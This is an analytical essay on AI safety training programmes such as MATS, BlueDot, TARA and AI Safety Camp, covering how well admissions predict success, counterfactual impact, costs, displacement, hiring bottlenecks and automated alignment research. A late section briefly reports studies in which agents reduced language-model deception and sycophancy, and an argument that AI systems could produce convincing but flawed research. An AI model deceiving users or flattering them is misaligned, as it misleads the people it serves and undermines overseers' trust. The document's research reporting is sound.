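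Chan had no olympiad results and avoided science subjects at school. In 2015 a workshop organiser told him he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI twice turned him down for an internship without an interview. He later worked at the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who led the Center's evaluations project, told him that managers had twice nearly fired her. These stories show that a rejection can be wrong, but not how often, because the post has no stories from people who were rightly rejected.

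The post's appendix has somewhat more systematic evidence. An anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time and rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, so the first impressions were neither too harsh nor too kind overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is a lot when most ratings were between 5 and 8. The correlation between the two sets of ratings would be about 0.4 if each had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and almost zero if each had a standard deviation of 1 point.

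The two people who now seemed most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". With a correlation of 0.4, that is not very surprising, and one would expect much the same from a fairly good hiring test. The exercise may overstate how accurate the first impressions were, because the researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, already knowing some of what had happened, and people tend to remember having been right.

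McCurdy and Woodside had a similar experience at Yale, where they helped run an introductory fellowship for students interested in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six criteria and admitted about 15 at a time. The organisers later ranked each group by engagement, from those who dropped out to those who went on to run the student society. The correlations between interview scores and engagement in four groups were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. McCurdy and Woodside then withdrew their earlier advice that other universities be selective.

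Commenters objected that a study of admitted students can't show whether the interviews worked, and one gave the same basketball example that critics have used against studies of elite performers. The authors replied that in two of the terms they had admitted most of the 22 people they interviewed, which limits the distortion from studying only admitted students. But four groups of about 15 are too few to rule out a correlation of 0.2. Engagement with a student society is also very different from research, and a promising researcher might have skipped meetings to do research. Admitting everyone above a basic standard was sensible for a discussion group with six volunteer facilitators, because each extra student required so little, but the same evidence would not justify it for a programme where each place costs tens of thousands of dollars.

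### A larger study of research training

American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research, face much the same selection problem and have decades of graduates. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 4,659 graduates from 80 programmes and more detailed records of 593 people from two medical schools. Whether taken alone or together, college grades, scores on the medical admissions exam and the number of years between college and the programme predicted none of the later outcomes they tested, which included time to finish, choice of workplace and time spent on research.

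For the two medical schools, the team also had the admissions committees' overall scores, which drew on essays, references and interviews. These didn't help predict who would drop out, how many papers people would publish or where they would work. An earlier study at Vanderbilt University, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, had found the same for the exam alone.

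These samples are far larger than any of MATS's, and the selection was milder, since about 700 of 1,800 applicants start a programme each year. The graduates' college grades ranged from 2.09 to the maximum of 4.00, so a narrow range can't explain the result for grades. Compensation still can, because someone admitted with a 2.09 average must have had an otherwise extraordinary application. The national sample also contains only people who graduated. Some outcomes also depend on taste. About 80% of the graduates worked in places the study counted as successes, such as universities and drug companies, and an exam score could hardly predict who would prefer private practice. The result for publications is more worrying for a research fellowship, because the committees were trying to predict something close to research ability.

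Selectors' beliefs can lead applicants to spend extra time preparing, even when the evidence for those beliefs is poor. More than 70% of MD-PhD programme directors thought that a gap after college, which most applicants spend in a research job, helped to predict who would finish. Brass and colleagues found no sign of this. But applicants seem to have noticed what directors wanted. Over a decade, the share of new students who had taken a gap of at least a year rose from about half to more than three-quarters. The extra research experience did not shorten their training.

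## What have open courses and selective fellowships in AI safety produced?

A programme can look up what its participants did afterwards even if it can't predict which applicants will do well. Several AI safety programmes have done this, and some report that most of their graduates now work in the field. Estimating how many of them would have entered the field without the programme is much harder.

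### BlueDot's 2022 course

The most complete follow-up of an open course comes from BlueDot. In 2022 its staff, then working at a local effective altruism group in Cambridge, ran an introductory alignment course that cost about £440 per student. They offered places to 342 of 450 applicants (76%), so the course was nearly open. But the applicants had largely selected themselves. Few people had heard of AI alignment in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so those who applied were probably more committed than typical applicants today.

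From application forms and CVs, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 participants were already working on AI safety. About two years later, staff searched for every participant online and also sent out a survey. They concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety about full time. BlueDot reports this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. Because staff looked everyone up, the count includes people who didn't answer the survey, which is true of few other figures in the field. But staff were evaluating their own course, and online profiles are often ambiguous enough to be interpreted generously.

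The increase of 105 people is much larger than the course's own effect. In their applications, 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. The course cost about £150,000, or about £7,500 for each of the 20. If "most" means only 11, the figure rises to about £13,700 per person.

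The course may have added more or fewer than 20 people. Public interest in AI grew sharply between 2022 and 2024, and some of the 20 would probably have found the field by another route. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course. If the course was decisive for all of the 20 and for one in ten of the 85, it added about 28 people at a cost of £5,300 each.

For comparison, BlueDot could have run the same online search for the 108 people it turned away. They were presumably weaker applicants, so the comparison would have favoured the course. But if a quarter of them had also been working in AI safety by 2024, the 36% would look much less impressive. BlueDot also can't say how many of the 342 finished, because the organisers didn't reliably record attendance at each session in 2022, though they do now.

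BlueDot Impact currently advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. A quarter of its 10,000 or more alumni would be at least 2,500 people, close to BlueDot's own estimate of the size of the whole field. So the 25% probably describes only recent graduates, includes work outside AI safety (BlueDot also teaches biosecurity), or counts people who already had such a role when they enrolled. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so its organisers never learn which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

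### Part-time courses, bootcamps and research camps

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) ran on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, for people who couldn't leave a job or a family for a full-time fellowship abroad. Participants worked in pairs through the materials of ARENA, a technical bootcamp in London, and then did a three-week project. TARA admitted 21 of 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 finished.

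A completion rate of 90% is far above that of any large open course, and the design probably helped. Participants paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and finished a project. They also had a partner expecting them every Saturday. Those who finished estimated, on average, that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the ARENA material alone. That is probably optimistic, since only 15% of the Harvard and MIT students who said they intended to finish an open course did.

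TARA cost A$899 per participant, with volunteers doing much of the organising. Soon after it ended, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had part-time AI safety roles, at a cost of about A$4,700 for each of the four. It is too early to tell whether any of them will stay in the field. ARENA's results from its sixth bootcamp are similarly early. At the end, four participants had confirmed offers, and participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them had risen from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10.

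ML4Good runs free, eight-day residential bootcamps with a technical track and a governance track. It is much more selective than BlueDot's 2022 course was, since a typical bootcamp gets 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. Each bootcamp costs around €30,000, or about €1,500 per place. ML4Good published an impact assessment in 2026 that includes a survey response rate, an estimate for alumni who didn't reply and a full cost per outcome. Its staff chose the outcome measures before sending the survey, but not before the bootcamps took place. They haven't compared participants with rejected applicants, but aim to do so for their next cohort.

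AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor. For an outside evaluation, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research tracked 101 people from three online camps. It found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Arb judged that eight of the 101 had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

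In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal. Only about one participant in ten replied, so if the camp was pivotal for none of the others, the true rate is 1.6%. Arb Research estimated the rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence, and calculated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Most of that range comes from the camp's budget, which the organisers put at $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

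The assessment isn't fully independent, because the organisers commissioned it and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Counting publications also misses engineers who joined the field without writing papers, and includes some people who would have published their first paper anyway. Still, Arb's lead investigator had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed, and the number of clear cases surprised him.

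### What MATS fellows do afterwards

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. People who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

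The first months after a fellowship could be difficult. MATS contacted the 36 people who had stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024, and 18 replied about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

MATS has newer data, but they are hard to use. Its survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. A table groups 106 of the respondents by cohort. Adding up its rows gives about 95% who worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% who worked at a frontier AI company. The two categories may overlap, since a safety team can belong to a frontier company. However, in the accompanying text, MATS puts the share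 at AI safety organisations at between 50% and 80% or more, so the table probably contains a coding error.

The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, and these answers are more useful. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The last three, which together had more than twice as many mentions as skills, help a candidate get a job but don't necessarily make anyone better at research.

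MATS now states on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", but it does not explain how it counted them. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in 2026 that an updated impact analysis was under way.

None of these figures shows how many fellows would have entered the field without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is easy to agree to, and the combined figure doesn't show how many people chose it.

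The survey also found that 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, considers this perhaps its most important result, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. Her suspicion is reasonable, but these alumni may have been willing to come unpaid because they expected the fellowship to change their careers.

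### The two kinds of programme compared

The table puts the figures side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | BlueDot, 2022 | AI Safety Camp, three online camps | TARA, 2025 | MATS, first four programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants admitted | 76% | – | 46% | about 3% in 2023 |
| People admitted | 342 | 101 tracked | 21 | about 157 |
| Finished | – | – | 90% | – |
| Later in AI safety | 36% after two years | 48% had published on AI or AI safety | 19% soon afterwards | 78% of those who replied |
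| Would not otherwise have entered | up to 6% | 5–10% | – | – |
| Cost per person admitted | £440 | $600–3,000 | A$899 | over $43,000 in the 2027 round |
| Cost per person who would not otherwise have entered | £7,500 or more | $12,000–30,000 as a middle range | – | – |

Programmes usually advertise the figure in the fourth row, but it is the least useful for comparing them. MATS chooses a few people who are already close to a research career, so a high share of its alumni would work in the field even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

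We can draw a firmer conclusion about cost. The stipend and computing budget for one MATS fellow would have paid for about 80 places on BlueDot's 2022 course. By BlueDot's estimate, those places would have brought in four or five people who would otherwise have done something else, while a fellowship place can bring in at most one. So unless BlueDot's estimate is several times too high, fellowships are an expensive way to attract newcomers. They are worth the money only if they make people better researchers or get them into useful work sooner.

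The comparison is unfair to fellowships in one respect, because the £7,500 doesn't include the further training a course graduate often needs before anyone will hire them as a researcher. Many people also go through several programmes. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 139 had also done another one. One commenter on the Arb assessment had started at AI Safety Camp, taken BlueDot's course at the same time and then gone to MATS, so all three programmes could count them as a success.

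The same problem affects organisations. In the 2024 MATS survey, an alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two Apollo founders among the camp's alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary. If so, each can truthfully claim full credit for Apollo, and a funder who adds up the claims will count it twice.

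### The audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, Thomas-Walters published an audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. She was new to AI safety and had no connection with any of the programmes. She used an AI system to find what each had published about its results, then checked every figure against the original page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
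|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

She estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes. The better-funded ones tended to publish less detail about their results. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it gives this figure only in recruitment posts. BlueDot has raised $35 million and does not explain how it calculated its 25% figure. AI Safety Camp, which has one of the smallest budgets, published Arb's full report, including the least flattering estimates. Kidd replied that the camp commissioned the report because it was struggling to raise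 money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one.

In the audit, Thomas-Walters slightly overstates the case by writing that every programme that mentions a counterfactual relies on participants' own reports. BlueDot also compared people's written plans with what they later did, and Arb looked up careers and publications. Those methods are better than a survey alone, but they still depend on someone's guess about what a person would have done otherwise.

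Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in the field, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. Applicants and other funders therefore can't learn from them. He thought the grantmaker might evaluate AI safety work better than outsiders could, because this requires detailed knowledge of the research. Other commenters answered that choosing between grants is a different task from measuring what a programme caused.

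### A near-miss study of fellowships

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellowship applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, as studies of early-career grants have done. Her main outcome would be whether someone is working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and her secondary outcome would be publications. Programmes already hold the application scores, and anyone can look up most of the outcomes online, so the study wouldn't need a survey or disturb a current cohort. A programme would need consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using their data.

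The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Suppose that 30% of applicants who narrowly miss admission are working in AI safety after 18 months, and that a fellowship raises this to 45%. A study would need about 160 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most fellowships admit between 12 and 120 people at a time, and only some of those are near the cutoff, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programmes. One commenter warned that if a study is too small, readers will take its failure to find an effect as proof that the programme doesn't work.

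Another problem at MATS is that each mentor ranks applicants separately, so there is no single cutoff. But the mentors' lists may provide an even better comparison group. In summer 2026, about 60 people whom a mentor was willing to take got no offer. Comparing them with the lowest-ranked people who got offers would require about three cohorts of that size. If MATS has kept mentors' rankings from earlier rounds, it could start the comparison now instead of waiting until 2028.

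A commenter with a background in global health distrusted retrospective studies because an organisation can run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result is good. Thomas-Walters recommended that a programme publish its outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. She also recommended that someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted decide which jobs count as successes.

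There is new evidence that studies without randomisation can be accurate. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used American tax records to estimate how job-training programmes affected earnings, and then compared their estimates with 37 randomised trials. Their typical error was about as large as that of the trials themselves. Chetty and colleagues attribute this to very large samples and detailed work histories, which no single fellowship has. The effects also varied a lot between sites and years of the same programme, so a pooled estimate for AI safety fellowships might describe none of them well. (Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.)

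Some training programmes have already used a comparison group. Future Academy, a fellowship not specifically about AI safety, mentions a control group in its evaluation, along with substantial uncertainty about all its results. It cost $11,000 per fellow and about $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". Staff calculate this contribution by multiplying the improvement in a fellow's career prospects by their guess at how much of it the programme caused. In a worked example the guess was 10%. A guess of 20% would have doubled the result, which is why an actual comparison is valuable.

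### Speed, mentors and the best few fellows

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to find people who would never have got there otherwise. This aim is coherent, and speed can matter a great deal. If 100 fellows each start useful work six months earlier, the field gains 50 years of research, the same as from ten new people who each stay for five years. But the claim that MATS speeds people up still needs evidence. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a near-miss study could measure speed too, because the time until someone's first role in the field is easy to observe.

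Kidd also objected to a suggestion that MATS randomise one round of admissions. He said mentors volunteer their time and want to work only with the strongest applicants, so MATS can't assign them fellows they didn't choose. He added that the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear, while advanced AI may be only a few years away. These are good reasons against a full lottery, but they don't apply to Thomas-Walters's design, which uses decisions that mentors have already made. A small lottery might also be possible among applicants whom a mentor considers equally good.

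Her design could also miss most of what a programme achieves, because a study of people near the cutoff would never include the best participants. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good wrote that the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 together.

Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to reach the field without help. They will achieve a lot, but the programme may deserve little of the credit, and it may make more difference to people near the cutoff. She agreed that a near-miss study can't measure the average effect on everyone admitted. It can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it helps less in deciding whether the programme should exist.

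Her answer works better for entry into the field than for quality. Suppose the best applicant would contribute 50 units over a career and has a 95% chance of entering the field anyway, while a borderline applicant would contribute 5 units and has a 30% chance. If a fellowship raises these chances to 97% and 50%, each place adds one expected unit, even though the effect on the best applicant's chances is much smaller. If a good mentor also makes the best applicant 10% more productive, that adds nearly five more units, which no study of the cutoff would detect. To measure this gain, a programme could compare its strongest fellows with equally strong people who turned down an offer or went elsewhere, though such people are rare and have their own reasons for leaving.

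Several commenters argued that selection is itself a service. An employer with little time for recruitment can treat a competitive fellowship as evidence that someone is good, much as it would a degree from a well-known university. The programme then saves employers work even if every fellow would have found a job anyway. Thomas-Walters accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Part of this benefit comes from reviewing applications, which doesn't require a ten-week fellowship. The fellowship also shows how someone does research over several months, which an employer can't learn from an application.

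### Displacement

A graduate who gets a job adds a researcher to the field only if they would not have entered it without the programme and nobody equally good would have taken the job. If an equally good candidate would have taken it, the graduate has only replaced them. Economists call this displacement, and it can make a programme look successful when the number of researchers hasn't changed.

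Suppose 100 graduates find jobs in AI safety, and 30 of them would not have entered the field without the programme. If employers would otherwise have filled 24 of those 30 jobs with equally good people, the programme has added six researchers, not 30 or 100. Some of the 24 people who were not hired may find other jobs in the field, which would raise the number above six, but they may displace others in turn.

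A graduate who displaces someone can still help by being better at the job, though the improvement is often small. If an employer ranks 100 applicants using scores that correlate 0.4 with ability, which is good for a single hiring method, the expected difference in ability between the first and the second is about 0.14 standard deviations. The improvement will be larger where few people are qualified, or where the employer would otherwise have left the job empty. Graduates who start new organisations may displace nobody directly, although they compete for grants.

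Displacement can also bias a near-miss study, because fellows and near-misses apply for the same jobs. In a hypothetical case, 60 fellows and 60 near-misses compete for 50 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 25. With it, the fellows have stronger CVs and get 35, leaving 15 for the near-misses. In the study, 58% of fellows and 25% of near-misses would be working in the field, which looks like a large effect, but 50 people have jobs either way. The MATS alumni who credited the programme with a better CV, contacts or a reference may have benefited in this way.

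None of the 17 programmes had published anything about displacement. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. Those placements are more likely to have mattered, but this doesn't show how good the next candidate was. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if that person had never applied.

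## Is alignment research short of applicants, mentors or jobs?

The value of a wider funnel depends on what limits the field now, because displacement is severe when the number of jobs is fixed and slight when employers can't find anyone suitable. Suppose 1,000 people good enough to train apply each year, mentors have room for 300 of them, and employers have 200 vacancies. Another 1,000 good applicants would let mentors choose better fellows, as far as their screening allows, but nobody would be added to the field and 1,000 more people would be rejected. Finding 100 more mentors wouldn't add anyone either, because there would still be only 200 jobs.

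### More fellows than the field can easily absorb

Field-builders expected research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot, said in October 2026 that about 2,000 to 3,000 people work full time on making AI go well. If four in five fellows went on to work in the field, which is roughly what the most successful programmes report, the field would grow by 50% to 100% in a year. It probably won't grow that fast, so many fellows will have to do something else.

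The surplus is smaller than it looks, because the count includes part-time online programmes and some people appear in it more than once. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports that about 11% of fellowship alumni went on to another fellowship. At ERA, one of the nine programmes in the data, the figure was 20%. Some of these people may be waiting for jobs. Others are probably moving from an easier programme to a harder one. That would fit ERA's record, since only half as many of its fellows had done a fellowship before ERA as did one afterwards.

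Mentors are also scarce relative to these numbers. At MATS's ratio of about 120 fellows to 100 mentors, 2,250 fellows would need almost 1,900 mentors, which is close to the lower estimate of the whole field's size. Programmes manage with fewer because the same mentors return for several rounds and some supervise larger groups.

The shortage, though, is of mentors whom programmes consider good enough, not of people willing to mentor. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. Some of those it turned down were presumably too inexperienced, but MATS can also fund only a limited number of places.

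### Why employers choose so strictly

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, and that there are too few senior researchers. An employer with money for five more people may therefore hire only one, and will want someone who needs hardly any supervision.

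This also explains why employers rely so heavily on references. A bad hire uses up scarce supervision, and interviews and publications don't show how much help a candidate needed. Employers trust a colleague who has worked with the candidate and whose standards they know. They learn little from ordinary academic references because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

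Employers want fellowships to assess people thoroughly and to assess many of them, which is hard to do at once. Some find three months too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. An employer that is short of supervisors should probably prefer the longer trial, since it most needs to know whether someone can work independently.

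Some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people but were short of posts because of internal rules on headcount. A larger supply of senior researchers would not ease that shortage, and more applicants would help only by raising the standard of those hired.

The interviews record impressions, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a crucial source of staff. But other employers describe the same constraint, including some that don't do research. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog (2026), reports that his organisation routinely hires fewer people than it planned to. The blogger Scott Alexander commented that he had once asked someone who wrote an earlier appeal for grantmakers why charities couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs, and was told that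 the work needed relatively senior people. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, replying that recent graduates had done very well as grantmakers, but that Coefficient Giving could take on only so many before it needed more experienced people to manage them.

### The case that the field is far too small

BlueDot's staff argue that a shortage of people is the field's main problem. In *Startup studio*, they estimate that about 2,000 people work full time on AI safety and that 100,000 will be needed by 2030. Similarly, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them".

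These claims are about work that nobody is doing, while rejected applicants judge by the number of vacancies, so both can be right. A neglected problem becomes a job only when somebody has money for it, can say what the work is, and can tell whether the new person is doing it well. BlueDot seems to accept this, since its *About this blog* advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs.

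Growing the field to BlueDot's target of 100,000 people would make the shortage of supervisors much worse. To get there from 2,500 people at the end of 2026, the field would have to grow to two and a half times its size every year until the end of 2030. If a quarter of its members could supervise, each of them would have to take on six newcomers a year. BlueDot doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure, and on its recruitment page, *Work with us*, it asks only for "thousands more people", a far easier goal.

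BlueDot's more practical answer is to look for people who create jobs. Its AGI Strategy course has attracted 15 founders who had each raised more than $1 million for earlier companies, and its startup studio looks for serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent. A founder with money can hire people without waiting for an existing organisation to expand, although the new organisation also needs experienced staff.

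New organisations usually need grants, and few people are available to assess applications. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Marcus Abramovitch, replying to Muehlhauser, doubted that this was too few. He calculated that there were about 28 people in the field for each grantmaker, many of whom worked at companies or in government and did not need grants. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that the calculation leaves out people who would enter the field if funded, and that finding a founder for a new project takes much longer than approving an application. Abramovitch agreed that finding founders takes longer, but thought a surplus of money might equally be a reason for some grantmakers to do the work themselves.

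The dispute depends on whether there are good founders who lack only a grantmaker's attention. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving has had strong success in finding them, often outside its own network. If that continues, adding a few grantmakers could create more jobs than adding many fellowship places.

### Empty places in oversubscribed fellowships

Some fellowships reject more than 95% of applicants and still don't fill all their places. Either a shortage of good applicants or poor screening could cause this, though people often take it as proof of a shortage.

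Suppose a programme admits only people it expects to be at least one standard deviation better than the average applicant, because anyone weaker would take more of a mentor's time than the research is worth. Of 1,000 applicants, 159 are that good. But the programme sees only their scores. If those scores have a validity of 0.35, about what MATS's reviewers achieved, a candidate must score 2.86 standard deviations above the mean for their expected ability to reach that threshold.

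| Validity of the screening | Applicants above the bar | Applicants whom the programme expects to be above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 159 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 159 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 159 | 77 |

If the first programme had 20 places, it would leave 18 empty while rejecting 157 people it wanted. Doubling the number of applicants would fill two more places, while raising the validity to 0.5 would fill all 20. A programme in this position needs more evidence about the applicants it already has, such as a longer trial or a reference from somebody who has supervised them.

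Places may also stay empty because the best candidates apply to several programmes and can accept only one offer. Some programmes may lack suitable people, particularly in governance, where a job can require citizenship, a security clearance or living in Washington or Brussels. A programme could distinguish these explanations by recording how many of its offers were declined and tracking what the applicants it narrowly rejected did next.

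### Managers, operators and people in mid-career

About 20 fellowships train researchers. Around seven others train people for work such as journalism, policy or founding organisations, and together produce about 300 fellows a year. Employers' experience suggests that this balance favours research too heavily. A research job advertisement often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. One for a programme manager may attract hundreds of applicants, but five or fewer with both the general competence and the knowledge of AI safety that the job requires. Research managers, who help several researchers plan and finish their projects, are especially hard to find, and each one could ease the shortage of supervision.

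Even the large AI companies need people whom research fellowships don't train. In his summary of his podcast interview with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Wiblin says Shah's safety team now finds it harder to get obviously useful measures adopted in a complicated organisation than to find the ideal approach. Managers at such companies told MATS that they mostly fill this kind of job with existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. A fellow who has spent three months writing a paper may be a weak candidate for such a job.

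Some hiring managers defend the emphasis on research because they find that they can teach a technical person to manage people, but can't teach a manager enough about the research to set its priorities. This argument works well for research managers but poorly for finance or communications staff. Ang (2026), in *What even is a generalist?*, agrees that the field needs a greater range of talent but questions what people mean by "generalist". A course can't prepare people for a role that nobody has defined. MATS has begun to respond by adding a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

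Many experienced professionals from other fields find it hard to get in, though they seem an obvious source of senior staff. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others say that employers couldn't interpret a career in government or product management, or screened for familiarity with the AI safety community rather than for competence. Fellowships, the usual way in, don't suit them either, because people with careers, and often families, would have to leave a job for three months with no promise of another. These accounts don't show how common the problem is, since people whose move went smoothly have less reason to tell their stories.

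Employers have some reason for caution. One found that candidates with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. A newcomer with wide responsibilities in a small organisation can also make serious mistakes about which problems matter. But another employer hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety but learned enough within weeks and became very valuable. For most jobs outside research, 15 years of experience is well worth a few weeks of learning, and a paid trial would protect the employer better than six more interviews.

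It may also be better to approach such people than to wait for them to apply. The organisers of the Praxis event used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks on AI safety, and helped those who were interested find a way into the field. This resembles recruiting olympiad medalists, except that the debaters are adults who could start work soon. It is too early to know how many will stay in the field, and debating skill may be a poor guide to judgement.

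### When AI does the research

In 2026, AI systems began to do some of the work that junior alignment researchers do. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine Claude agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They recovered 97% of the performance that the strong model loses when it learns from the weaker model rather than from correct answers. The work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $22 per agent-hour, including computing. In the autumn 2026 round, a MATS fellow's stipend and computing budget came to about $75 an hour, although an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

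*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extended this to ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents repeatedly proposed and tested training methods and data. Their best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety and the researchers closed 20%.

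The experiment shows that an employer with a measurable fault to fix may no longer need a junior researcher to try one remedy after another, which is a large part of what many fellows do. It doesn't show that the people are worse researchers, because they had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their methods after seeing results.

Much alignment research has no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest AI systems could produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems would notice. If so, making research easier to produce increases the need for people who can tell good work from bad.

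In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI can do that judging. They had a model write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them. From the scores, they chose 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently preferred one by a wide margin. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

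The researchers themselves agreed only 53% of the time at first, about as often as they would by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgements. All the proposals came from one model, so many may have been about equally good. Still, employers say they most want this kind of judgement, which they call research taste, and people already in the field often can't agree on who is right. This gives them another reason to rely on a trusted colleague's opinion. It also makes the supply of good judgement hard to measure, let alone increase.

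Employers who spoke to MATS expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They already find that experienced engineers get more out of AI agents than juniors, who tend to accept badly designed code that others must then rewrite. A senior researcher who spends an hour checking an agent's work gets a result the same day, while the benefit of an hour spent teaching a junior may take two years to appear, so if everyone chooses the agent, nobody will train the next senior researchers.

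Newcomers may remain useful for some time. People in Anthropic's fellowship did at least part of the work in three of these studies, including the two on automated research, so the demand for people to build and test such systems has so far grown. A beginner with agents can also try 20 ideas in the time that two used to take, and may learn to choose between ideas faster. Nobody has yet tested this, and it may not happen if people learn to judge experiments mainly by struggling through them.

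### How long a new recruit takes to become useful

Someone who joins a programme today will take time to become an independent researcher, meaning one who can choose and finish a project without close supervision. The table gives estimates of this delay based on the lengths of current programmes. MATS closed its autumn applications about four months before its ten-week fellowship began, and OpenAI's fellowship, listed in *Safety Fellowship*, lasts almost five months. Another six to twelve months of supervised work usually follows.

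| | Found at 16 | Found at 20 | Found at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a fellowship starts | 24–72 months | 8–24 months | 5–12 months |
| Fellowship | 2.5–5 months | 2.5–5 months | 2.5–5 months |
| Further supervised work | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |
| Total | 2.7–7.4 years | 1.4–3.4 years | 1.1–2.4 years |
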